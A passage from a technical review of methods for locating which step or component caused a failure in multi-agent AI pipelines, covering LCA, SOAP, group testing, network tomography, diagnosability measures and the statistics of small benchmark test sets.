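The proof also requires a temperature below about 0.24 for runs of up to ten steps, and it does not allow 0.5 or more for runs of any length. The main experiments used a temperature of 1, so the theorem does not cover them. It also does not show that training on a limited number of runs will find the minimum.

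### How well LCA finds the first error

Jia and colleagues trained LCA on 445,000 mathematical solutions, using only labels for whether each final answer was correct. They tested it on *ProcessBench*, in which people marked the first wrong step, if any, of each solution. F1 here is the harmonic mean of how often the model finds the exact first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a sound one.

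The table compares LCA with two other ways of training the same language models. ImplicitPRM also learns from final answers, but spreads the credit evenly over the steps. PQM needs an estimate of where the first error is, obtained by continuing solutions many times from intermediate steps.

| Method (language model) | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
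| LCA (Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters) | 65.7 | 48.7 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
| PQM (same) | 55.7 | 43.9 | 28.5 | 24.5 | 38.1 |
| ImplicitPRM (same) | 45.2 | 36.3 | 23.5 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| LCA (Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters) | 48.4 | 42.1 | 30.3 | 29.4 | 37.6 |
| PQM (same) | 34.4 | 38.3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| ImplicitPRM (same) | 54.8 | 34.1 | 22.2 | 12.4 | 30.9 |

LCA had the best average with both models and needed no extra continuations. With the larger model, though, its advantage came from the two easier sets, and it scored lower than PQM on the two harder ones. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, it accepted 84.6% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 11.3% of flawed ones.

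When LCA works, its scores can jump very clearly. One problem is to count the ways 14 delegates can sit in a row if each country's delegates stay together. The solution multiplies 6 by 518,400 in its third step and gets 3,104,400 instead of 3,110,400. LCA's scores for the four prefixes were 0.14, 0.07, 0.99 and 0.99.

Another experiment gave much better results. A model with 4 billion parameters reached an average F1 of 64.3 at a temperature of 0.2, close to the result of training on step labels and better than attention, conjunctive and mean pooling. But for this experiment Jia and colleagues made the run labels from human step labels, counting a solution as failed if it contained any marked error. The any-fault rule therefore held by construction, whereas it may not hold for an operator's outcome flags.

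They also tested how much violations of the rule would reduce performance. When they replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones but kept the label "correct", the average F1 fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Lucky successes alone therefore probably don't explain why LCA did so much worse with real final answers. The two experiments also used different language models, training data and temperatures, so the cause is hard to identify. Random replacement may also do less harm than real outcomes, where solutions with the same kinds of error may repeatedly be labelled "correct".

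LCA also came close to step supervision on questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology, with an F1 of 46.0 compared with 49.5. The run labels again came from step labels. Both models wrongly reported an error in about two thirds of the sound solutions, so matching step supervision was not a high standard. As in the mathematical experiments, finding the best temperature, here 0.03, required some step labels.

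Each of these solutions is a single text in which one writer produced the steps in order. In a pipeline, several components may work in parallel, so "everything up to a step" can include outputs that the step never used. Prefix labels also cannot distinguish a harmless early error from a later one that causes the failure. If the planner writes dollars instead of euros in a question about percentage growth, the mistake doesn't affect the answer, but every prefix from the plan onwards contains an error, even when the failure began with the retriever.

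Repairs cause a related problem, since a prefix that once contained an error remains positive even after a checker has corrected the error. Jia and colleagues propose removing withdrawn content before scoring, but they did not test this. Once the retriever had fetched the right figure, the model would score the trace without the forecast, and the score could fall again.

### Tracing errors back through attention

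Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, addresses inherited errors by first scoring each step for signs of failure, then passing part of that score back to the earlier steps that the step seems to depend on. SOAP learns from failed runs without step labels and needs no successful runs.

If every run in the collection failed, the outcome flag is the same for all of them, so it cannot help distinguish one step from another. SOAP relies instead on errors being rare. Even in a failed run, most steps are ordinary, so a step that lacks the usual patterns is suspicious.

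An open language model reads each trace, and SOAP represents every step by the model's average internal activations over that step's text. A singular value decomposition then finds the main directions in which the steps of the reference runs lie. SOAP selects a band of these directions and calculates q, the average squared projection of a step onto them. The step's own score is

S = 1 / (q + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A step that has little in common with the selected patterns gets a high score.

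To estimate which earlier steps a later one depends on, SOAP uses the language model's attention. For each step t, the weight w(i, t) is the share of attention that its text gives to earlier step i. The final score of step i is

S(i) + c × B(i), where B(i) = Σ w(i, t) S(t) / Σ w(i, t)

Both sums run over the later steps, and c sets the strength of the correction. (This is the attention inside the language model, not attention pooling.)

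Suppose that in one of the runs with a wrong column name, the faulty plan initially scores 0.6, the code tool's error message 0.8 and the writer's apology 0.1. All of the code tool's attention goes to the plan, while the writer's is split 0.3 to the plan and 0.7 to the error message. With c = 0.6, the plan's final score is 0.6 + 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1) / 1.3 = 0.98. The error message gets 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86, so SOAP blames the planner. In a run where the code tool misspelt the name, a sound plan might initially score only 0.2. With the other numbers unchanged, its final score would be 0.58, below the error message's 0.86, so SOAP would blame the code tool.

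The correction can still identify the wrong component. With these numbers, it attributes the failure to any plan whose own score is above about 0.48, even if the code tool made the mistake. Attention suggests what a step used, but a step can use a sound plan and still introduce an error of its own.

In a real trace from Magentic-One, the task was to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD from Hartford to Colombia. At step 8, the web agent ignored an instruction to look up DHL's rates and opened a FedEx form, which showed no price. The controlling agent recorded the FedEx rates as found, and the run looped without progress until step 73. When each step was scored on its own, step 73 scored slightly higher than step 8 (0.00265 against 0.00259). The correction raised step 8's score to 0.00274 and left step 73's unchanged, so SOAP chose step 8, the step the annotators had marked.

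### SOAP's results

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested SOAP on several sets of failed traces, including Who&When. The table shows results for methods that use the same language model, Qwen3.5-9B, without access to the correct answer. CORRECT retrieves known error patterns to help a model read the trace, and StepFinder is a classifier trained on traces with labelled errors.

| Method | Right step, generated teams | Right step, hand-built system | Right agent, generated teams | Right agent, hand-built system |
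|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the trace all at once | 17.5% | 11.5% | 56.6% | 48.3% |
| CORRECT | 29.1% | 3.5% | 59.8% | 47.1% |
| ErrorProbe | 39.7% | 21.8% | 53.4% | 65.5% |
| StepFinder | 15.9% | 13.3% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| OAT | 16.7% | 10.1% | 40.5% | 53.1% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% | 60.3% | 67.8% |

SOAP found the decisive step more often than any other method, but it was only slightly better at identifying the agent responsible. On that task, CORRECT came within one percentage point of SOAP on the generated teams, and ErrorProbe came within three points on the hand-built system. An engineer who only wants to know which component to repair therefore gains much less from SOAP than the step results suggest.

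Using a stronger model to read the traces also narrows the gap. With GPT-5, ErrorProbe found 49.2% of the decisive steps for the generated teams, slightly more than SOAP, but only 16.1% for the hand-built system. FAMAS had higher step accuracy than SOAP on the hand-built system (41.4%), but it was tested on all 58 traces, while SOAP was tested on samples of 29. SOAP takes less than a second per trace and ranks every step. Its top three steps included the decisive one in 74.6% of traces from generated teams and 42.5% of those from the hand-built system.

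Most of this accuracy comes from the steps' own scores. Without the correction for dependence, SOAP found 39.2% of decisive steps for the generated teams and 33.3% for the hand-built system. The correction added 8.5 percentage points on the generated teams but only 1.1 on the hand-built system, where the traces are longer and errors have more time to spread. With another language model, it added 6.9 points on the generated teams and nothing on the hand-built system. On the two sets of traces from TraceElephant, it added at most 2.3 points.

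Part of the gain on the generated teams could come from favouring earlier steps. The final step has no successors, so the correction can never raise its score, but it usually raises the scores of the other steps. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested this by replacing attention with a penalty that grows with a step's position. The steps' own scores plus this penalty found 40.7% of decisive steps, compared with 47.6% for SOAP. Attention therefore seems to add something beyond position, but the difference is only about four of the 63 test traces. None of their baselines uses position alone.

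The gain also depends on how many connections SOAP keeps. On the generated teams, its accuracy was 47.6% when each step passed its score back only to the earlier step that received the most attention. Accuracy was 40.2% when each step could pass its score back to all earlier steps, the same as when simply averaging all later scores. But on one set of TraceElephant traces, keeping a single connection lowered accuracy from 21.0% to 15.9%, which was worse than making no correction. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose this and other settings using traces with step labels.

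There is modest evidence that failed runs are useful as a reference. When the reference runs came from MCP-Atlas, step accuracy on the generated teams was 42.9% with failed runs and 38.1% with successful ones. On the hand-built system, both gave 28.7%. Random directions, which contain no information about any runs, still reached 33.3% on the generated teams after the other settings were retuned. Much of SOAP's accuracy on the generated teams therefore comes from the language model's representation of the steps, the correction and the tuning, and the failed runs add about 14 percentage points.

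## Whether runs differ enough to separate the components

LCA and SOAP need the text of each step. With just a coverage record and the outcome flags, an engineer can separate two components only if some runs use one without the other. How much the runs must differ depends on whether a faulty component fails every time it runs or only sometimes.

### Components that fail every time

Suppose an access key has expired, so the retriever fails whenever it runs. Finding a lasting fault like this is a group testing problem. Group testing began when the US Army screened recruits for syphilis in the 1940s. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2026) describes how Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several men and testing the mixture, which is positive if at least one of them is infected. The any-fault rule is the same, with runs in place of pools and components in place of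 men. If 10 of 1,000 men are infected, Dorfman's scheme can find them with at most 200 tests, 100 on pools of ten and then up to 100 on individuals from the positive pools.

Later schemes choose each test based on earlier results. Binary splitting tests half of the items, keeps the half that contains the fault, and repeats. Once a test has shown that one of 16 items is faulty, four more tests find it. No method can guarantee success with fewer, because three yes-or-no results have only eight possible patterns.

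An engineer working from an old log can use only the runs it records. *Counting and localizing defective nodes by Boolean network tomography* (Galesi and Ranjbar, 2021) gives the limit for a single fault: *m* tests can tell apart at most 2ᵐ − 1 items, if each item appears in at least one test. Three runs can therefore separate at most seven components. Locating several simultaneous faults requires more varied runs. Suppose two of a pipeline's four components are broken, and an engineer clears every component that appears in a successful run and blames the rest. By a bound that Aldridge and colleagues report, this method needs at least four different runs to be guaranteed to work, for example one for each component on its own.

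Pipelines rarely allow such freedom, because most components need input from others. Boolean network tomography deals with a similar restriction. It looks for broken nodes in a communication network by sending messages across it, and each message has to follow a connected path. Ma, He and colleagues (2015), in *Network Capability in Localizing Node Failures via End-to-end Path Measurements*, write the problem as

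R ⊙ w = c

R is a table with a row for each path and a column for each node, and an entry is 1 if the path crosses the node. The list w holds the unknown node states (1 for failed), and c holds the path results. The symbol ⊙ means that a path fails if it crosses at least one failed node. For a pipeline, R is the coverage record and c is the list of outcome flags.

The table shows three routes through the accounts pipeline and the results that different lasting faults would produce.

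| Route | Components used | Retriever broken | Planner broken | Writer broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All four | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| No code tool | Planner, retriever, writer | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| No retriever | Planner, code tool, writer | Succeeded | Failed | Failed |

If only the third route succeeds, the planner, the code tool and the writer must be working, so the retriever must be broken. If all three routes fail, 13 of the 16 possible combinations of broken and working components fit the results. The planner alone could be broken, or the writer alone, or the retriever and the code tool together.

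Ma and colleagues state the general condition that the results can distinguish two sets of failed nodes only if some path crosses exactly one of the sets. They call a node *k*-identifiable if the results always determine whether it has failed when at most *k* nodes in the network have failed. In the table, the retriever is 1-identifiable but not 2-identifiable, because every run fails when the planner is broken, whether or not the retriever works. In that case, the engineer would have to repair the planner before learning anything about the retriever.

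Control over the routes can make failed nodes much easier to identify. Ma and colleagues give an example with four nodes that might fail. The default paths never crossed one of them, so operators could not determine its state, and they could determine the state of another only if at most one node had failed. When operators could choose any path without loops, they could identify all the failed nodes if no more than three had failed. When a message could also go to a node and return the same way, they could test every node separately.

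The shape of a network also limits how many failed nodes can be identified. Galesi and Ranjbar (2019), in *Tight bounds for maximal identifiability of failure nodes in Boolean network tomography*, proved that only one failed node is guaranteed to be identifiable in a tree-shaped network, and found that adding links to real networks could raise this number. *On Fundamental Bounds of Failure Identifiability by Boolean Network Tomography* (2019) derives upper limits on how many nodes can be identified from a given number of paths under various routing rules. A pipeline in which one controller always delegates work through a fixed hierarchy may be similarly hard to diagnose.

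### Components that fail sometimes

Ma and colleagues assume that a failed node stays failed throughout the measurements. But most AI components err on only some tasks, so a component used in a successful run may still have caused a failure in another. The corresponding problem in networks is loss tomography, which estimates how often each link loses a message. In *A Network Coding Approach to Loss Tomography* (2010), the success rates of a path's links determine the path's success probability, and some links cannot be distinguished from each other.

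If errors are independent and any error makes a run fail, a run succeeds with a probability equal to the product of its components' success rates. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(success) = Σ log(1 − qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the error rate of component j, and the sum runs over the components that took part. Each distinct route gives one equation.

Suppose the planner errs in 5% of runs, the retriever in 20%, the code tool in 10% and the writer in 2%.

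| Route | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.670 |
| No code tool | 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.745 |
| No retriever | 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.838 |

If all four components always run, we can learn only the overall success rate, 0.670, from the log. That rate would be the same if each component erred 9.5% of the time or if the writer erred 33% of the time and the other three never erred.

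The second route gives the code tool's error rate as 1 − 0.670 / 0.745, or 10%. The third gives the retriever's as 1 − 0.670 / 0.838, or 20%. The planner and the writer remain an ambiguity group. Their success rates multiply to 0.931, so either could err up to 6.9% of the time if the other never did. Neither can be as unreliable as the retriever, so the results are enough to decide what to repair first.

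Estimating every component's error rate requires more routes than finding a single permanently broken component. For example, a pipeline might have one route that uses all four components, one that uses only the planner and the writer, and one that uses only the code tool and the writer. Each component takes part in a different set of routes, so the outcomes would identify any one that was permanently broken. But three routes give only three equations for the four unknown error rates. Determining all four rates requires at least four routes with independent equations.

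A route that adds no new equation can still test the assumptions. If the pipeline also has runs with neither the retriever nor the code tool, their success rate should be 0.931. The other rates then predict 0.745 × 0.838 / 0.931 = 0.670 for the full pipeline. If the full pipeline succeeds only 60% of the time, the retriever and the code tool may interfere, or the routes may handle tasks of different difficulty.

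The estimates also need many runs. With 1,000 runs on the full route and 1,000 without the code tool, the estimate of the code tool's error rate has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 5% to 15%. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many runs. Splitting the same 2,000 runs unevenly, with 1,900 on the full route and 100 without the code tool, raises the standard error to about 5.5 points. Even a large log may therefore give only an imprecise estimate for a component that almost always runs.

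### What an error rate says about one failed run

Suppose the engineer knows all four error rates exactly, and a run of the full pipeline fails. As in the noisy-OR model, the probability that the retriever made an error in that run is its error rate divided by the pipeline's failure rate, 0.20 / 0.330, or 61%. The probability is 30% for the code tool, 15% for the planner and 6% for the writer.

The retriever is therefore the best guess for this failure. It is also the best guess for every other failure of the full pipeline, because the coverage record is the same each time. An engineer who always blames it will be wrong in 39% of cases, and more data of this kind will not lower that error rate.

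The rates predict the benefit of a repair. A perfect retriever would raise the success rate from 67.0% to 83.8%, which would prevent 51% of failures. The retriever erred in 61% of failures, but in some of those another component erred too, so repairing the retriever alone would not prevent them.

### When the task determines the route

The calculations above compare routes as if they all received the same tasks. In practice, a planner or routing rule usually chooses components to suit the task, which can make a harmless component look faulty.

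Suppose a pipeline calls a statistics tool only on hard tasks, and the tool never makes a mistake. If hard tasks succeed 60% of the time and easy ones 90%, the formula gives the tool an error rate of 1 − 0.60 / 0.90, or 33%. The bias can also make the estimate too low. If the tool instead errs 10% of the time and runs only on easy tasks, those tasks succeed 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90), and its estimated error rate is 1 − 0.81 / 0.60, or −35%. The negative estimate is obviously wrong because an error rate can't be below zero, but the 33% is plausible enough to go unnoticed.

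Comparing tasks of equal difficulty would remove the bias, but this log contains no hard tasks run without the statistics tool. So however long the log is, the engineer cannot tell whether the tool or the difficulty of the tasks caused the extra failures.

An error handler can look like the most likely cause of failure because it runs only after something has gone wrong. Suppose the retriever returns nothing in 100 of 1,000 runs. All 100 would fail without the handler, which tries another source and saves 40 of them. The failure rate is still 60% in runs that use the handler, compared with 5% in the rest, where 45 of 900 fail.

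| | Failed | Succeeded | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler ran | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| Handler did not run | 45 | 855 | 95% |

The formula gives the handler an error rate of 58%, although it prevented 40 failures and caused none. The Ochiai score is similarly misleading, at 0.59 for the handler and 0.32 for every component that always runs. If the handler never prevented a failure, its outputs would also violate LCA's assumption that runs with a sound beginning sometimes succeed.

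Random routing solves this problem. When a task could take either route, the system chooses one at random and records the choice. If half of the hard tasks skip the statistics tool, both halves will succeed about 60% of the time, which shows that the tool is harmless. For the handler, the system has to make the random choice after the retriever has returned nothing. Runs with the handler will then succeed 40% of the time and runs without it will always fail, so the handler clearly helps. Since random routing would give some users worse answers, the engineer may prefer to experiment on copies of past tasks. Sending each task through both routes also ensures that the two sets of tasks are equally hard.

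Random routing does not make errors independent. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that two components never err on easy tasks but each err independently on 40% of hard ones. Each component's overall error rate is 20%. Runs that use both components succeed 68% of the time, and runs that use only one succeed 80% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 1 − 0.68 / 0.80 = 15%. This estimate is too low because the two components' errors tend to occur in the same runs. Using only the hard tasks gives 1 − 0.36 / 0.60 = 40%, the correct rate for those tasks. An engineer who can sort tasks by difficulty should therefore estimate the rates separately for each group.

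### Measuring how well a set of runs can separate components

Software engineers have tried to express how useful a set of tests is for finding faults as a single number. Perez, Abreu and van Deursen (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Program Spectra Diagnosability*, propose a measure called DDU, for density, diversity and uniqueness. It needs only the coverage record:

DDU = (1 − |1 − 2ρ|) × G × U

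- **Density**, ρ, is the share of cells in the coverage record that contain a 1. The best value is 0.5. If most components run every time, successes and failures do little to separate them, and if few run together, the tests miss faults that require a combination.
- **Diversity**, G, is the probability that two runs chosen at random used different sets of components.
- **Uniqueness**, U, is the number of ambiguity groups divided by the number of components. (A component that shares its pattern with no other counts as a group of one.)

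Ten runs of the accounts pipeline might include four full runs, three without the code tool and three without the retriever. The density is 34/40 = 0.85, so the first factor is 0.30. The diversity is 0.73, and the uniqueness is 3/4 because the planner and the writer appear in the same runs. The product of the three factors is about 0.17. It would be 0 if all ten runs had used the full pipeline.

The ideal set of tests would exercise every possible combination of components. Four components have 15 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion, so Perez and colleagues designed DDU as a practical substitute. The best density depends on the fault. If a failure requires two components to run together, the best density is about 0.71, because runs that use few components rarely include both.

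Perez and colleagues first tested DDU on more than half a million simulated coverage records, in which they planted one to three faults. Finding the faults never took much searching when a record had a high DDU. The faulty components worked properly up to 75% of the time. The components in the accounts example do so 80% to 98% of the time, so their errors would be harder to trace.

A further experiment used 186 real bugs in Java programs. For each bug, a tool generated one set of tests to maximise DDU and another to maximise branch coverage, the share of the program's branches that the tests execute. The DDU tests made the fault easier to find in 77% of cases. They put the real fault first in the ranking for 26% of bugs, compared with 6% for the branch-coverage tests. There were also more DDU tests, with a median of 374 per bug compared with 291, which may explain part of the gain.

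The results were much weaker for tests that developers had already written. Ang (2018), in *Exploring DDU in Practice*, planted faults in classes (units of code) from five open-source Java projects and measured how much searching each fault required. The correlation between DDU and effort was −0.046, not statistically significant. A second experiment compared the first half of each class's tests with the full set, and increases in DDU correlated only weakly with decreases in effort (−0.223). Ang concluded that DDU was useful only for generating tests. These results give engineers little reason to rely on a pipeline's DDU to predict how easy its faults will be to find.

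One reason may be that DDU ignores the sizes of the ambiguity groups. *Diagnosing Software Faults Using Multiverse Analysis* (Chatterjee, Chatterjee et al., 2020) compares two sets of tests for a program with six components. One set leaves an ambiguity group of four and two single components, and the other leaves three pairs. Both sets have the same DDU, but a developer might have to inspect three sound components before finding a fault in the group of four, and at most one before finding a fault in a pair.

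Their alternative, Ulysis, assumes that each component in turn is faulty and calculates what share of the other components have the same pattern. The score is the average of these shares, so lower is better. The two sets of tests score 0.4 and 0.2, and the ten accounts runs score 0.17. On real Java bugs, tests generated with Ulysis put the fault among the top five suspects 34% of the time, compared with 24% for DDU. They reduced the search effort for 55% of the bugs but increased it for 32%. The calculation assumes a single fault that causes a failure whenever the faulty component runs, so it suits an expired key better than a retriever that errs on one task in five.

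Neither measure accounts for why a component ran. Adding the error handler to the accounts pipeline would create new routes and could improve both scores, even though comparing those routes gives the wrong answer.

### Creating the missing differences

An engineer who can design new routes should choose those that split the largest ambiguity groups. *Prioritizing Tests for Fault Localization through Ambiguity Group Reduction* (Gonzalez-Sanchez, Abreu and colleagues, 2011) presents RAPTOR, an algorithm that automates this choice for software tests. RAPTOR calculates how many working components a developer would inspect on average before finding a fault, then picks the test that reduces this number most relative to the test's cost. It doesn't need error rates or the outcomes of earlier tests. In experiments with several programs, it reduced costs by 40% on average compared with the next best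 method.

If all four accounts components always run, the expected number of wasted inspections is 1.5. A route that skips only the code tool lowers it to 0.75, and one that also skips the retriever lowers it to 0.5. RAPTOR would therefore select the second route if both cost the same. Skipping one component at a time is simpler for estimating error rates, though, because each comparison then gives one component's rate directly.

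The planner and the writer always run, so the engineer has to bypass one of them in some runs to separate their error rates. For standard questions, a fixed plan that someone has checked could occasionally replace the planner's output. These runs would succeed 70.6% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the full pipeline, which gives the planner an error rate of 5%. The planner's and writer's success rates multiply to 0.931, so the writer's error rate is 2%.

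A bypass must not shift the work to another component. If the writer does the arithmetic whenever the code tool is skipped, the writer may make new mistakes. The comparison then measures how much better the code tool is at arithmetic than the writer, not the code tool's error rate.

If the pipeline can't run without a component, the engineer can swap in another version of it. Suppose a new planner errs 3% of the time instead of 5%, which raises the pipeline's success rate from 67.0% to 68.4%. From the outcomes, the engineer can learn only the ratio of the old planner's success rate to the new one's, which is 0.979. Since the new planner can succeed at most 100% of the time, the old one can succeed at most 97.9% of the time, so it must err at least 2.1% of the time. Combined with the earlier upper limit, this puts the old planner's error rate between 2.1% and 6.9%, and the writer's between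 0 and 4.9%.

Detecting the improvement from replacing a component takes few runs if the old version is bad and very many if it is good. The table shows how many runs the old and new versions each need for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level, if the new version is perfect.

| Component replaced | Error rate | Success rate after the swap | Runs with each version |
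|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 20% | 83.8% | 100 |
| Code tool | 10% | 74.5% | 580 |
| Planner | 5% | 70.6% | 2,700 |
| Writer | 2% | 68.4% | 18,000 |

Real replacements are imperfect, so they need more runs than this. The engineer can save runs by testing all four components at once. If the engineer chooses between each component's two versions independently at random for every run, each version will appear in about 1,000 of the 2,000 runs, and the same runs can be used for all four comparisons.

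## Whether there is one right answer, and how methods are tuned and tested

Benchmarks check whether a method blames the right step, and most accept only one answer per run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that this is a mistake because people disagree about how the run should have gone. In its example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code, so they blame different steps.

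People could disagree in a similar way about the accounts run. Those who think a plan should specify "reported figures, not forecasts" will blame the planner, while those who think a retriever should distinguish between them will blame the retriever. Reruns may show that either correction makes the run succeed, but not which component was supposed to prevent the error.

### How often annotators agree

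*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 runs, 169 from the hand-built system Magentic-One and 120 from automatically assembled teams. Three experts independently marked every step as correct or incorrect, explained each fault and described what the agent should have done. The work took about 346 hours in total.

Of the steps that at least one expert marked as faulty, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The experts had instructions to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same mistake, so a strict expert will mark many steps that the others leave out, even if all three agree on where the run went wrong. The 16.2% therefore doesn't measure how often experts agree on the decisive error.

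To label its training data, *ReCast* had three language models each read 1,496 failed traces and name one root-cause step per trace. All three agreed on 766 traces (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346 (23%). People decided the remaining 384 (26%). The models could agree and still be wrong, since they may share biases such as blaming late steps. *ReCast* uses the usual definition of the decisive error, but its labels come from votes and reviews, and were not checked by rerunning the traces.

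An explicit benchmark rule settles some disagreements, such as whether to blame a checker that misses another component's mistake. Others remain because nobody has specified what each component is responsible for.

Software engineers have a similar problem when a bug consists of missing code. In *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, Pearson, Campos and colleagues note that 30% of bug fixes only add code, and that the programmer could often have put the new code in several places. In one example, three positions would have worked equally well. They listed all the valid positions for each such bug and accepted any of them as correct. A benchmark for pipelines could also accept any of several steps as correct, provided that the component at each step could have avoided the error with the information it had.

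### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

MP-Bench ranks the steps of each run by how many experts marked them. Each model reads the trace three times and ranks the steps by how often it flagged them. The benchmark compares the two rankings using nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most widely agreed faults come first. One version of the score considers only the top five steps and gives much more weight to those that all the experts marked. The other covers the whole ranking and gives disputed steps more weight than the first version does. The table shows both scores for the hand-built system.

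| Model | Top five, favouring agreed steps | Whole ranking, more weight on disputed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.440 (1st) | 0.571 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.437 (2nd) | 0.444 (5th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.431 (3rd) | 0.496 (4th) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.425 (4th) | 0.541 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.375 (5th) | 0.553 (2nd) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 (6th) | 0.389 (6th) |
| Random order | 0.128 | 0.223 |

The top four scores in the first column are so close that their order may be due to chance. GPT-5.1's rise from fifth to second is more substantial, so which model looks best can depend on whether disputed steps count.

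*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that scores on earlier benchmarks were low because each failure had a single label. The experiments don't settle this, because they don't score the same predictions both with and without the single label. Newer models, repeated readings and a more forgiving measure could also explain the better results.

An engineer who wants a list of plausible faults can get more from running several different models than from running one repeatedly. The paper tested four combinations of three models, with each model reading the trace once. All four beat the best single model reading it three times, scoring 0.479 to 0.496 on the hand-built system, compared with 0.440.

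### Step labels in methods that train without them

LCA and SOAP learn without step labels, but their developers used step labels to choose the settings. An operator who has only outcome labels could not choose settings this way.

LCA's main setting is the temperature of its pooling function. Jia and colleagues tried 20 values, from 0.1 to 2.0, and chose 1.0 because it gave the best F1 on the step-labelled MATH problems in *ProcessBench*. They explain that they could not choose the temperature using their training data because it contained only outcome labels.

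Tuning on run labels can even select the wrong setting. Suppose a model trained at a temperature of 0.2 marks only the last prefix of the failed accounts run, while one trained at 1 correctly marks the last three. The first model's pooled prediction of failure is 0.974 and the second's is 0.803, so the first predicts the outcome better, but it places the error at the writer instead of the retriever.

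The best temperature also depends on the data. As Jia and colleagues raised it, F1 fell on the easiest problems and rose on the two hardest sets, so an engineer can't assume that 1.0 will suit other data.

The labels used for tuning account for part of LCA's advantage with the larger of its two language models. With that model, LCA's average F1 was 2.1 points higher than that of PQM, the next best method, but only 1.0 point higher when the MATH problems are excluded. With the smaller model, whose temperature was not tuned separately, LCA still leads the next best method by 6.2 points without MATH.

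SOAP requires more choices. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used 30% of the traces as unlabelled reference data, 20% with step labels to choose settings, and 50% for testing. They first chose a layer of the language model and a band of directions, with 210 possible bands per layer. They then chose among 168 combinations of attention layers, correction strength and number of connections. To make all these choices, they had about 25 labelled traces for the generated teams in Who&When and about 12 for the hand-built system. With 12 traces, getting one more right raises accuracy by about eight percentage points, so the setting that scores highest can easily do so by chance.

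The choice of directions mattered much more on the generated teams than on the hand-built system. Before the correction for dependence, SOAP found 39.2% of decisive steps on the generated teams with the chosen band. With all 20 leading directions it found 12.2%, about the same as choosing a step at random (12.1%). On the hand-built system, it found 33.3% with the chosen band and 31.0% with all 20 directions. Outcome flags can't guide the choice because every trace failed.

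SOAP uses its few labels efficiently. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on the same labelled fifth. SOAP found 47.6% of decisive steps on the generated teams, compared with the classifier's 43.9%, and 34.5% on the hand-built system, compared with 20.7%. But moving SOAP to another pipeline may require new labels. When the researchers tested reference data from one set of traces on another, they used labelled traces from the new set to choose the settings again.

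### What 63 or 29 test traces can show

SOAP's test sets contain 63 traces from generated teams and 29 from the hand-built system. If a method finds a share p of the decisive steps in n traces, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For SOAP, this gives √(0.476 × 0.524 / 63), or about 6 percentage points, on the generated teams and about 9 points on the hand-built system. Its accuracy on similar new failures could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 60% for the generated teams and from 20% to 53% for the hand-built system.

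Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues averaged results over three random splits, with a standard deviation across splits of less than 3 points in both cases. They describe SOAP's lead over ErrorProbe on the generated teams as about three standard deviations. But all three splits draw on the same 126 traces, so the standard deviation across them doesn't measure how much the result would change with new failures. Averaging over the splits uses more of the traces than a single split would, which reduces the standard errors to roughly 5 and 7 points.

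The table applies the same calculation to differences between methods. ASCon is a model that combines the context of each step with the interactions between agents, and ReCast ranks steps using a language model's internal activations. Both are trained on step labels. The last column is for a single test set and treats the two methods' mistakes as independent. Its values will usually be somewhat too high, because both methods tend to get the same traces right.

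| Comparison | Test traces | Accuracy | Gap in points | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOAP and ErrorProbe, generated teams | 63 | 47.6% and 39.7% | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| SOAP and ErrorProbe, hand-built system | 29 | 34.5% and 21.8% | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| SOAP and OAT, generated teams | 63 | 47.6% and 16.7% | 30.9 | 7.9 |
| ReCast and CHIEF, generated teams | 124 | 45.4% and 39.8% | 5.6 | 6.3 |
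| ReCast and CHIEF, hand-built system | 58 | 33.3% and 24.1% | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| ReCast and ASCon, *Who&When Pro* | 1,251 | 91.4% and 82.7% | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Only SOAP's lead over OAT and ReCast's lead over ASCon are more than twice their standard errors. SOAP's lead over ErrorProbe on the generated teams is five traces out of 63. Even if the two methods had agreed on all the other traces, a difference of five would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

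When every method used the same language model, SOAP also had the highest step accuracy on all five sets of traces that Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested, with each of two models. That consistency is more convincing evidence for SOAP than any one of the small gaps. But reliably distinguishing an accuracy of 48% from 40% would take about 600 traces if the methods' mistakes were independent, and Who&When has 184.

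### Returning a range of steps

A method can return a range of steps that probably contains the decisive error, instead of naming one step. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to determine how large the range must be.

One version, right filtration, removes steps from the end of a trace and keeps the beginning. To include the decisive error in at least 80% of traces, it works as follows:

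1. A language model scores every step in a set of failed traces whose decisive steps are known.
2. For each trace, the method adds up the scores from the first step to the decisive one and divides by the total number of steps.
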